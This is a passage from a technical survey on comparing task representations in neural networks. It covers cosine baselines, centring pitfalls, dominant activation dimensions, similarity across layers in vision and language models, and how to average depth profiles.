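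Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples of different tasks in one prompt. In Llama-3 8B, the vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, roughly in proportion to the mixture. When they inserted a weighted average of two task vectors, the model gave some probability to both tasks' answers, but it gave irrelevant answers more probability than it did with mixed examples. They plotted the vectors on two axes chosen to separate the tasks, so the plot leaves out most of the space's dimensions. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for sequences from tasks seen in training. The weight on each task vector approximately followed that task's probability, given the examples so far.

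Ambiguous prompts can make two tasks look alike. The example "2 → 4" fits both doubling and adding two, so a set of prompts full of such examples would pull the two tasks' mean vectors together. Even if the vectors for tasks A and B are orthogonal and equally long, a vector halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Before comparing tasks, researchers should check that the model performs each one accurately on their prompts.

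### A component common to all prompts

The main source of false similarity is a component that all the prompts share. It can come from the language, the prompt template, the last token or the model's usual pattern of activity at that layer. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, for example, activations late in a sequence were close to the sum of two parts, one for the task and one for the most recent tokens. If two tasks' prompts always end in the same token, both tasks' mean activations include the part for that token.

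Let two task directions be a = m + u and b = m + v, where m is the component they share and u and v are specific to each task. Suppose m, u and v are orthogonal, with |m| = 3 and |u| = |v| = 1. Then a·b = 9 and both a and b have a squared length of 10, so their cosine similarity is 0.9. Subtracting m from both leaves u and v, whose cosine similarity is 0.

If u and v have a cosine of c instead of 0, the overall cosine is (9 + c)/10, which ranges only from 0.8, when the task-specific parts are opposite, to 1, when they are identical. The bigger problem is that the overall cosine ranks task pairs correctly only when the task-specific parts are equally long. For example, if |u| = |v| = 3 and c = 0.5, the overall cosine is 13.5/18, or 0.75. This is lower than the unrelated pair's 0.9, even though the task-specific parts are more alike.

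A set of vectors is anisotropic if the vectors point in similar directions on average. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) used cosines to measure how much a word's representation changes with its context, which anisotropy would distort. If random pairs of words have an average cosine of 0.99, for example, then two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than random words usually are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average cosine between random words at each layer.

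The right baseline for the cosine similarity between two tasks comes from other prompts or tasks in the same model, not from randomly generated vectors. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) shows that cosines between random vectors cluster more tightly around zero as the number of dimensions grows. With 4,096 dimensions, 95% of them fall below about 0.026. Average cosines between a transformer's activations are far higher, so almost any two tasks will exceed the random-vector baseline.

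How one uses the baseline also matters. In *Modular Arithmetic*, the cosine between sums with the same units step fell over four layers, but the baseline, the cosine between random pairs of sums, fell faster. The last column below divides the difference between these two cosines by its maximum possible value, 1 minus the random-pair cosine.

| Layer | Same units step | Random pairs | Difference | Difference ÷ (1 − baseline) |
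|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 17 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 18 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

The raw scores fall with depth, the differences rise, and the rescaled differences hardly change. In the example with m, u and v, the rescaled difference equals c, the cosine of the task-specific parts, if those parts have equal length and are unrelated in random pairs. Real activations probably only roughly meet these conditions. Still, neither the falling raw curve nor the rising difference is good evidence that the effect of the shared step changes over these layers.

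### Centring, and how it goes wrong

A more direct correction is centring, which subtracts an estimate of m from each task's mean before taking the cosine. We have to estimate m because we can't observe it by itself. The obvious estimate is the average of the means of the tasks under comparison, but this does not work with only two tasks. Their average is m + (u + v)/2, and subtracting it leaves (u − v)/2 for one task and (v − u)/2 for the other, so the cosine is −1 whatever the tasks are.

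Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) described the same problem in neuroscience in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*. They simulated brain responses to faces and houses that had a correlation of 0.3. After they subtracted the mean of the two responses, the correlation was −1. Some earlier studies had taken such negative correlations as a sign of opposing brain activity.

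With more tasks, the problem shrinks but doesn't disappear. Suppose N tasks have orthogonal task-specific parts of length 1. After we subtract the tasks' mean, the inner product of any two is −1/N and each squared length is 1 − 1/N, so the cosine is −1/(N−1). More generally, if the N centred vectors are equally long, their pairwise cosines average −1/(N−1), however similar the original tasks were. Centring on the tasks' mean can therefore show which pairs are closer than others, but not whether the tasks are similar overall.

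*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped activations from Pythia-160m into clusters and found that the average cosine between the cluster centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after centring. In DinoV2, an image model, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001. The values before centring show that the common component was substantial. The paper treats the values near zero as consistent with centres that spread evenly in all directions, but centring pushes the average towards zero even when the centres are not evenly spread.

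A broad reference set that excludes the two tasks gives a better estimate of m. If the set consists of K other tasks, again with orthogonal parts of length 1, then two unrelated tasks have a cosine of 1/(K+1). This is slightly above 0 because the same error in the estimate of m is subtracted from both tasks. The table shows the cosine that each choice gives for two unrelated tasks, where the correct value is 0.

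| What the researcher subtracts | Cosine between two unrelated tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| The true common component m | 0 |
| The mean of the two tasks | −1 |
| The mean of 20 tasks, including the two | −0.05 |
| The mean of 20 other tasks | 0.05 |
| The mean of one other task | 0.50 |

If a single "neutral" prompt is the reference, any peculiarity of that prompt appears in both results with its sign reversed. The last row matters because using such a reference is tempting.

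A reference set must also resemble the prompts. Suppose 4 of the 9 units of squared length in m come from the prompt template and the rest from ordinary text. Subtracting the average activation on web pages removes only the part from ordinary text, so the cosine between the unrelated tasks is still 4/5, or 0.8. The reference set should use the same template, with as many different tasks as possible.

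Garrido and colleagues recommend usually leaving the mean in, since the original correlations are easier to interpret. They make an exception when all conditions are extremely similar. Transformer activations often are, so it seems best to report the cosines before and after centring, and to name the reference set.

### A few large dimensions

Anisotropy can come from just a few dimensions. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine between two vectors a and b into the contribution of each dimension, a_i b_i / (|a||b|). They used 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in each of four language models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the later layers, one to five of the 768 dimensions usually dominated the cosine. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single dimension contributed about 99% of the average cosine.

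A dimension with a large but constant value raises every cosine, and centring removes this effect. A dimension that also varies widely from token to token is more of a problem, because it determines which pairs score highest. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. They also set individual dimensions to zero inside the running models. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated the cosines barely affected the predictions. Many of the dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops or to the first token of the text. Two tasks could therefore get different scores merely because only one task's prompts end in a full stop.

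Their most successful remedy was to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over a large sample. This brought the cosines closer to people's ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions varied too much. For tasks, the standard deviation should come from individual prompts in the reference set. If it is calculated from only two task means, standardising turns every coordinate into 1 or −1, and the cosine is −1 again. A drawback of standardising is that it gives a dimension that contains mostly noise as much weight as any other.

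Newer models can have the same problem. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, asked whether language models represent negation in the same way in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in negation and subtracted the average activation of the positive sentences from that of the negative ones. They compared the resulting directions across languages, then set the largest dimension to zero and recalculated the cosines.

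| Model | Average cosine between languages | With the largest dimension set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.658 | 0.657 |

With one dimension removed, all six models have similar cosines for negation across languages, between 0.64 and 0.68. The raw cosines are much higher in the two larger Gemma models than in the others because that dimension raises them. In Gemma 3 1B, the dimension lowers the cosine because it makes up over half of the squared length in one language and almost none in another.

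Nguyen and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activations during translation and found that this could insert or remove a negation in the output. Setting the large dimension to zero changed the success rate by less than one percentage point on average, so the dimension that accounted for most of the similarity in the larger Gemma models was almost unrelated to negation. Using matched sentences did not solve the problem, even though the subtraction cancels whatever the positive and negative sentences have in common.

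The size of the effect depends on the model and the token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the largest values concentrate at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. Averaging over all the tokens in a prompt can therefore bring in an extreme value that the last token doesn't have. If two vectors share one entry and it grows without bound, their cosine approaches 1, as *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves for image models.

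Researchers can check for this by listing the dimensions with the largest contributions a_i b_i / (|a||b|) at each layer and recalculating the profile without them. They should remove these dimensions only from the recorded activations, because removing them from the running model can damage its performance.

### Matching the prompts

If a task and its prompts always vary together, no later correction can fully separate them. For example, if every translation prompt ends in "French:" and every arithmetic prompt ends in "=", the difference between the means includes the difference between those endings. It is better to give both tasks the same template, the same kind of input and the same answer format. Xiong and colleagues came close to this with one set of tasks, in which every input was a pair of numbers joined by "@" and the model had to copy the first, copy the second or add them, depending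 on the examples.

Where full matching is impossible, the researcher can measure the effect of the format by writing the same task in two templates. If changing the template lowers the cosine as much as changing the task does, the score reflects the template at least as much as the task. Nguyen and colleagues ran this kind of check by asking for translations of the same English sentences into three languages. The cosines between the negation directions rounded to at least 0.99, so the requested language made little difference.

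Researchers should apply the same corrections at every layer, using each layer's own reference mean and standard deviation. Joining the vectors from all layers and taking a single cosine is a form of averaging in which layers with large activations dominate.

### Cosines between weight changes

The older kind of "task vector", as Hendel and colleagues acknowledge, is the change that fine-tuning on a task makes to a model's weights:

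$$\tau_A=\theta_A-\theta_0$$

Here θ_0 is the list of all the weights before fine-tuning and θ_A is the list afterwards. The cosine between τ_A and τ_B shows whether training on the two tasks moved the weights in similar directions. It requires no prompts or token position, but each task needs its own training run, and the result can depend on the training settings as well as the task.

The cosine between two tasks' activations can be low while the cosine between their weight changes is high, or the reverse. For example, a model may already be able to translate and do arithmetic, with very different activations for each. If fine-tuning on either task mainly teaches it to answer without an explanation, the weight changes may be similar. Conversely, two tasks with similar activations may need different weight changes because the model is weak at each for a different reason.

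Cosines between weight changes are also on a different scale, because weight changes can contain millions to billions of numbers, and random vectors of that size have cosines extremely close to zero. A cosine of 0.02 may be well above chance and still too small to be useful in practice. Low cosines therefore don't prove that two tasks have nothing in common. In *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), the cosines between weight changes looked nearly uniform and didn't show groups of tasks that were visible with another measure, pointwise mutual information. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* defines this measure by how well a model fine-tuned on one task predicts the answers to another, relative to a model fine-tuned on that other task.

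## How the similarity of two tasks changes with depth

Vision networks trained separately on different tasks usually have the most similar representations in their first layers, and the similarity falls towards the output. Comparing a network before and after fine-tuning gives a similar pattern. In language models, the representations of the same question in two languages often become more similar up to the middle layers, then less similar near the end. Both patterns are hard to interpret, because the inputs alone can make early layers look similar, and late layers often differ even between networks trained on the same task.

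### Separately trained vision networks

Dwivedi and Roig compared Taskonomy networks and found very high RSA scores after the first block of the encoder for every pair of tasks. Kornblith and colleagues also found that the early layers were similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting* (2023) compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on artificial versions of it. Similarity was again stronger in the early layers, and the curves of similarity across layers also reflected how closely each version resembled the original.

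The usual explanation is that low-level features, such as edges and patches of colour, are useful for almost any visual task, while later layers have to compute features specific to one task. This would explain why *Multi-Task Learning for Visual Scene Understanding* (2022) uses similarity scores at several depths to decide where tasks should stop sharing layers.

But similarity also falls with depth when the task stays the same. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* trained ten copies of each of two image networks from different random starting weights. For every pair of copies, it measured the distances between 1,000 images at each layer and computed the share of variance in one copy's distances that the other's explained. In one of the networks, All-CNN-C, this share dropped to 44% with depth, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. A correlation of 0.66 between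 late layers trained on two different tasks therefore wouldn't be evidence that the tasks differ.

This ceiling depends on the task. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained networks to classify either the shape or the texture of the same images. Networks trained on the same task generally had more similar representations than networks trained on different ones, but two texture networks were much less similar than two shape networks. A shape–texture profile therefore needs to be compared with both the shape–shape and texture–texture profiles.

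### What the shared inputs contribute

Early layers can also have similar representations because the networks receive the same images. If a first layer multiplies each input x by a wide matrix W of independent random weights, the inner product of the activations for two inputs, Wx_i · Wx_j, is on average proportional to x_i · x_j. The same is true of a second network with different random weights. Both tables of inner products are therefore approximately proportional to the table for the raw images, and the CKA between the networks is high even though neither has been trained. Later layers add more nonlinear steps, which distort the arrangement of the inputs, so this source of similarity should weaken with depth, producing the same falling curve as shared low-level features would.

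Comparisons with untrained networks should separate the two explanations, but the results conflict. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks are much less similar to untrained ones than to each other, which suggests that the early resemblance requires training. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) found that the first layer of a trained ResNet can have a CKA of nearly 1 with the same layer before training, and cites an earlier value of slightly above 0.8 for a ten-layer network. The amount of early similarity due to training seems to depend on the architecture and on how the network was trained.

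Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated the problem with two pairs of ResNet-18 networks. They made the first pair effectively random by adding large random numbers to every weight of a trained network. The second pair consisted of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the random pair had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the trained pair had only 0.95. (With so few images, the chance baseline of ordinary CKA probably contributed to both scores.)

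Their correction treats input similarity as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate without any other connection. The researcher first computes a table K₀ of the inner products between the raw inputs, alongside the usual table K for each network's layer. A regression then finds the multiple of K₀ that best fits K, and the researcher subtracts it:

$$\tilde K=K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K_0,K\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle}$$

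The final score is calculated from the two corrected tables in the usual way. RSA uses the same procedure with tables of distances. After the correction, the random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher, as expected. Since 0.43 is still well above zero, a corrected score also needs to be compared with scores from untrained or randomised networks.

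The earlier networks [3D, X] and [3D, Y] had a CKA of 0.99 because of D, the difference between street scenes and medical scans. If D accounts for nearly all the variation in the raw images, K₀ is close to DD′. The regression then subtracts 9DD′ from both tables, leaving XX′ and YY′, and the corrected score is 0.

CKA can't be used with negative eigenvalues, which the corrected tables may have, so Cui and colleagues discard them. This can undo the correction. Suppose the raw images contain all three features, so that K₀ = 9DD′ + XX′ + YY′, and each network differs from its input only in lacking one feature. The cosine similarity of the two corrected tables is about −0.01, but it returns to 0.99 after the negative eigenvalues are discarded. RSA with rank correlation doesn't need this step. For CKA, it would be sensible to also report the cosine similarity of the corrected tables before the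 eigenvalues are discarded.

To test the correction at different depths, Cui and colleagues compared each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, and checked whether each pair scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. The table gives the share of the 50 pairs that did when the random networks were made by adding noise.

| Block | CKA | Corrected CKA | RSA | Corrected RSA |
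|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the correction, CKA can tell trained networks from random ones in four blocks instead of two. The gain was smaller when the random networks had shuffled weights instead of added noise, because ordinary CKA already detected every such pair in block 3. Almost nothing worked beyond block 4. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers really differ, since the two datasets contain different classes. They also acknowledge that the effect of the input may no longer be linear there, in which case subtracting a multiple of K₀ would not remove it. Detection in deep blocks improved when they subtracted the previous layer's table instead, but this also removes whatever the networks have in common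 from all earlier layers.

The correction also changed conclusions about transfer. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian text and compared each copy with the original. One would expect the copy to stay closer to the original when the fine-tuning language is closer to English. The correction raised the rank correlation between language similarity and representation similarity from −0.36 with ordinary CKA to 0.92, but this large change depends on the order of only four languages. For four kinds of image, the correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.90. The correction barely changed the average correlation between similarity and accuracy on corrupted photographs, which went from 0.139 to 0.145.

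### Fine-tuning

A fine-tuned network starts from the original network's weights, so comparing the two shows how much training on the new task has changed each layer. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on chest X-rays and also trained the same architecture on the X-rays from random weights. The table shows the CKA between pairs of these networks.

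| Networks compared | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy and pretrained original | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned copies | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned copy and network trained from random weights | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| Two networks trained from random weights | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

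Similarity to the original (first row) falls steadily with depth, as expected if late layers need to change most. But a copy's similarity to the original is a poor guide to its similarity to another copy. In block 1, each copy's table has a cosine of 0.46 with the original's. If the copies had moved in unrelated directions, their CKA with each other would be about 0.46², or 0.21. It is 0.82, so they moved in much the same way. Two copies fine-tuned on different tasks should therefore be compared directly. In block 4, even copies fine-tuned on the same task have a CKA of only 0.16, so a score that low between copies fine-tuned on different tasks would not show that the tasks differ.

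The last two rows conflict with the other vision studies and show that similarity in early layers is not always high. Two networks trained on the same X-rays have almost no similarity in their first layer, whereas Cui and colleagues found a first-layer CKA of 0.99 between networks that were effectively random. The cause is unclear, but the studies used different images and training settings, and they may have used different methods to turn a convolutional layer's grid of activations into a vector.

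Language models of the same period also changed in their later layers. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer model BERT on three tasks and used RSA to compare each copy with the original. On Wikipedia sentences, the copy trained on MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original in the second-to-last layer. The copy trained on SQuAD, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The copy trained on dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical relations between words, began to diverge at layers 4 and 5.

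Part of this shape may come from the training method. Gradients can shrink as they pass backwards from the output, so layers near the output change most whatever the task. Merchant and colleagues suggest this explanation, but it can't easily explain why parsing changed so many more layers than MNLI did. They also tested whether the changes mattered by freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning. On MNLI, performance hardly dropped as long as the last two layers could change. On SQuAD, it dropped significantly when three or fewer layers could change, and on parsing it dropped with fewer layers frozen. The tasks came in the same order as in the RSA curves, so the depth of the change seems to depend partly on what each task required.

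The curves also depended on the probe set. The MNLI and SQuAD copies differed from the original much more on text from their own task than on Wikipedia. The 0.84 for MNLI therefore applies to text from outside the task, and the curve for the same two networks is steeper on MNLI sentences. The pattern also does not hold for every model. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) also fine-tuned on MNLI and found that mainly the top layers changed in BERT and ELECTRA, whereas XLNet changed drastically.

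Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, supplied a baseline that the earlier studies lacked. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from random weights and found that its early layers still changed less than its later ones. Small changes in early layers are therefore normal in any training and do not show that a new task has reused old features. To show reuse, a researcher has to compare the change with that in another training run.

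Their own comparison used random labels, which a network can only memorise. Starting from random weights, the network changed less on random labels than on correct ones, especially in its early layers. Starting from pretrained weights, however, its representations changed more as the labels became more random. With completely random labels, the fine-tuned network's representations ended up closer to those of its original random weights than to those of the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, a different but meaningful task, changed the early layers more than continuing with CIFAR-10 did, but much less than random labels did. Preserved early layers are therefore some evidence that two tasks share structure, provided that a control such as random labels shows the layers could have changed.

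### Forgetting after a second task

Training a network on a second task often damages its performance on the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each and trained image networks from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families on one after the other. They used CKA to compare each layer's representations before and after training on the second task, and found that similarity was high in layers near the input and lower in those near the output.

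They then checked this result by freezing or resetting some of the layers. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it. Resetting the highest layers to their weights from the end of the first task restored much of the lost accuracy, while resetting the lowest layers did not. Two common remedies for forgetting, replaying old examples and penalising changes to the weights, mainly kept the higher layers stable. Still, a large change in representation does not always cause forgetting. With another method, weight orthogonalisation, the higher layers can change by an arbitrarily large amount without the network forgetting the first task.

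Greater similarity between tasks sometimes reduced forgetting and sometimes increased it. A network that first learned to tell ships from trucks, for example, forgot less when the second task also involved objects than when it involved animals. But a network that first learned two animal and two object classes together forgot the object classes more than the animal ones when it was then trained on an object task. Ramasesh and colleagues attribute this difference to what the networks learned first. Training only on objects does not require a network to represent animals separately, so a later animal task interferes with what it has learned. The four-class network has already learned to separate animals from objects, which protects the animal classes during the object task.

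In a simplified model where only the last layer keeps learning, a training step on a new input changes the output for an old input in proportion to the inner product of their features. If the features are orthogonal, the old output stays the same and the network forgets nothing. If the two tasks are identical, the inner product is large, but further training does no harm. Forgetting is worst between these two extremes. The similarity of two tasks thus depends on what the network learned before, and higher similarity does not always mean less interference.

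### Language models: a plateau in the middle

The evidence for a plateau in language models comes mostly from comparisons between languages. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B reasoning questions in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, and recorded the activation at the last position of each prompt. For the same question in two languages, the cosine similarity between activations rose to a plateau through the middle layers and fell near the output. For different questions in one language, it fell, stayed low and rose again at the end. The pattern in the first few layers varied between cases, which the researchers attribute to differences in how the languages split into tokens.

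They propose that early layers turn text into concepts, middle layers reason with them, and late layers turn the result back into text. A component common to all activations could not easily produce these curves by itself, because a change in its size would push both curves in the same direction. The opposite trends are therefore better evidence than either curve alone. They show that middle layers respond more to content and less to language, but not that those layers perform the reasoning. A simpler explanation for the final rise is that the model is about to produce words in the same language and often in the same answer format.

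*LinguaMap* found similar curves when it averaged representations over all the tokens in a prompt. In Bloom-7.1B, the cosine between English and other languages was 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers, but in layers 24 to 30 it fell as low as 0.42 for Hindi and 0.36 for Arabic. In Qwen-3-32B, the cosine was roughly flat from layer 6 to layer 55, at near 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. After layer 55, the languages diverged only slightly. These values still need to be compared with a baseline from unrelated prompts.

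Fine-tuning gives some independent support for the role of the last layers. Training only the last layer of Bloom or the last two of Qwen made the models answer almost always in the right language, while training randomly chosen layers ruined their accuracy. *LinguaMap* also presents the unchanged curves in the middle layers as evidence that the fine-tuning stayed local, but those curves could not have changed, because training the last layers doesn't affect activations in earlier ones.

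If late layers diverge because the model must write in different languages, similarity should not fall in the late layers of a model that doesn't generate text. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) includes one such model, LaBSE, which only encodes sentences. LaBSE's average cosine similarity between languages was 0.63 in the first layer, 0.76 in the middle and 0.75 in the last. In a Qwen model from the same study, it rose from 0.59 in the first layer to 0.92 in the middle.

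*Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) found no late fall in similarity in a model that generates text. It compared the model's activations on causal reasoning problems written in English, in Chinese and in reordered versions of each. It took the activations at the last token of the causal information and used only problems that the model solved in both forms. All the pairs converged to fairly high cosine similarities in the final layers. The token position may explain the difference, since the late layers prepare the next token, and two prompts with the same continuation should converge there. Using only solved problems could also matter. A late fall or rise should therefore be interpreted together with what the model was about to output.

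Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, also found a peak in the middle layers, but compared abstract patterns rather than languages. They gave eight open models 400 sequences of words to complete. Each sequence followed one of eight patterns, such as ABCDDCBA, with different words each time. They built an ideal table in which two sequences had a distance of 0 if they followed the same pattern and 1 otherwise, and correlated it with the distances between the models' representations at each layer. The correlation was negligible in early layers, peaked on average at 47.5% of the models' depth and declined towards the output. The peak's location varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Models with a higher peak correlation also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.71, though across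 only eight models).

The early layers in this experiment probably reflect the individual words, which the ideal table ignores. Middle layers group sequences by the pattern, and late layers have to represent the particular word that comes next. This fits the cross-language curves well. But the experiment compares each layer with a table that the researchers designed, so it only shows where one task's structure is clearest. Two tasks could each have their clearest structure at 48% of depth and have nothing in common there.

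The broadest survey, *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026), compares the layers within each of 31 models on 30 text tasks. One of its measures follows the main directions of the representation from layer to layer and records where this path bends most sharply. On average, the sharpest bend came at 56% of the model's depth in embedding models built on bidirectional encoders, 89% in embedding models built on text-generating models, and 78% in ordinary language models. A boundary between stages in one kind of model therefore may not lie at the same depth in another.

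Jiang and colleagues also report slightly sharper bends for classification than for retrieval, but architecture mattered far more than the type of task. The average curvature was 0.137 for classification and 0.132 for retrieval in the encoder models, 0.142 and 0.132 in the embedding models built on text generators, and 0.346 and 0.345 in the language models.

None of these studies directly measures how similar two tasks such as translation and arithmetic are across the layers of one model. Their results suggest that two tasks with the same content in different wording should be most alike in the middle layers. Tasks with different content but the same language and answer format may be most alike in the early and late layers, as Shao and colleagues found for different questions.

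### Why neighbouring layers resemble each other

Depth profiles in transformers are usually smooth, partly because of the architecture. If a layer's update to the residual stream is small compared with what is already there, the activation's direction barely changes. Shao and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.95 between neighbouring layers late in the reasoning stage, in one case across layers 23 to 28. Similar scores at ten consecutive layers are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent measurements.

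Shao and colleagues call these layers idle, but the cosine alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If a component common to all prompts makes up 95% of an activation's squared length, a layer could replace the rest with an orthogonal vector of the same length and the cosine would still be 0.95. The pruning studies they cite are better evidence of redundancy, because removing later middle layers did less damage than removing earlier ones. When comparing tasks, it would help to subtract the common component before measuring how much neighbouring layers differ.

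### Whether the shape survives a change of measure

The fall in similarity with depth is fairly robust in vision networks. In *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting*, similarity was higher in the early layers under CKA, a rank correlation of each image's 100 nearest neighbours, and the overlap between its 30 nearest neighbours. However, all three measures compare arrangements of the same images, so the shared inputs could raise all of them in the early layers, and their agreement does not rule this out.

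The middle plateau depends more on which similarity score is used. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compared two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, using features extracted from each layer by sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that split an activation into many rarely active parts. SVCCA scores formed the familiar hump, rising from about 0.35 in early layers to a peak of 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, then falling to an average of 0.37 for the larger model's last layer. On other scores in the same study, some of the highest similarities were between early layers and between late ones. The study compared models rather than tasks, but a researcher who reported only one of these scores could have drawn the opposite curve.

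*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found a similar disagreement within single networks. It computed average cosines, distances to nearest neighbours and estimates of intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary. In language models, image transformers and convolutional networks, the cosines changed very differently across the layers from the other two measures. In the image transformers, the cosines hardly changed. The three measures describe different properties, so a peak in one cannot confirm a peak in another.

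Changing the measure is most informative when both measures assess the same property but have different weaknesses. For separate networks, one could compare debiased CKA with neighbour overlap, each with and without the correction for input similarity. For tasks in one language model, one could compare cosines before and after centring, at more than one token position. If the similarity peak moves or disappears, its location should not be used as evidence of where the tasks' representations converge.

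## Averaging similarity across layers

The simplest aggregation is the mean of the depth profile. For D layers, it is

$$\bar s=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{l=1}^{D}s(l)$$

The mean weights every layer equally and doesn't depend on the order of the layers, so very different profiles can have the same mean, as in these invented examples with four layers.

| Profile | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Mean |
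|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Profile P suggests that the network represents the two tasks similarly in early layers and differently in later ones. R suggests that the representations converge in later layers, perhaps because different inputs lead to the same kind of answer. Q suggests partial similarity throughout. In P and R, no layer scores near the average of 0.5, since every layer scores either 0.1 or 0.9.

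### Which layers enter the mean

The mean also depends on which layers the researcher records. Suppose the similarity of two tasks is 0.9 throughout a network's early layers and 0.1 throughout its late ones. Recording six early layers and two late ones gives a mean of (6 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/8, or 0.7. Recording one of each gives 0.5, although the network and the tasks are the same. Recording more layers doesn't necessarily help, because extra layers from a stretch where the similarity barely changes give that stretch more weight in the mean but provide little new information.

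Sometimes the software determines what counts as a layer. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared 20 convolutional image networks and counted convolutions, activation functions, normalisation steps and dropout steps as separate layers. Dropout switches off random neurons during training but normally does nothing afterwards, so recording its output in a trained network counts the previous layer twice. DataParallel, a wrapper that lets a network run on several processors, had the highest similarity of any layer type. It was included in the mean like any other layer, although it does no image processing itself.

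One remedy is to weight the layers. If the early and late stages each get half the total weight, each of the six early layers gets 1/12 and each of the two late layers gets 1/4, which brings the mean back to 0.5. But this requires knowing where the early stage ends, and Jiang and colleagues found that the sharpest change comes at different depths in different kinds of model. It is simpler to record one point after every block and use the same points for every pair of tasks.

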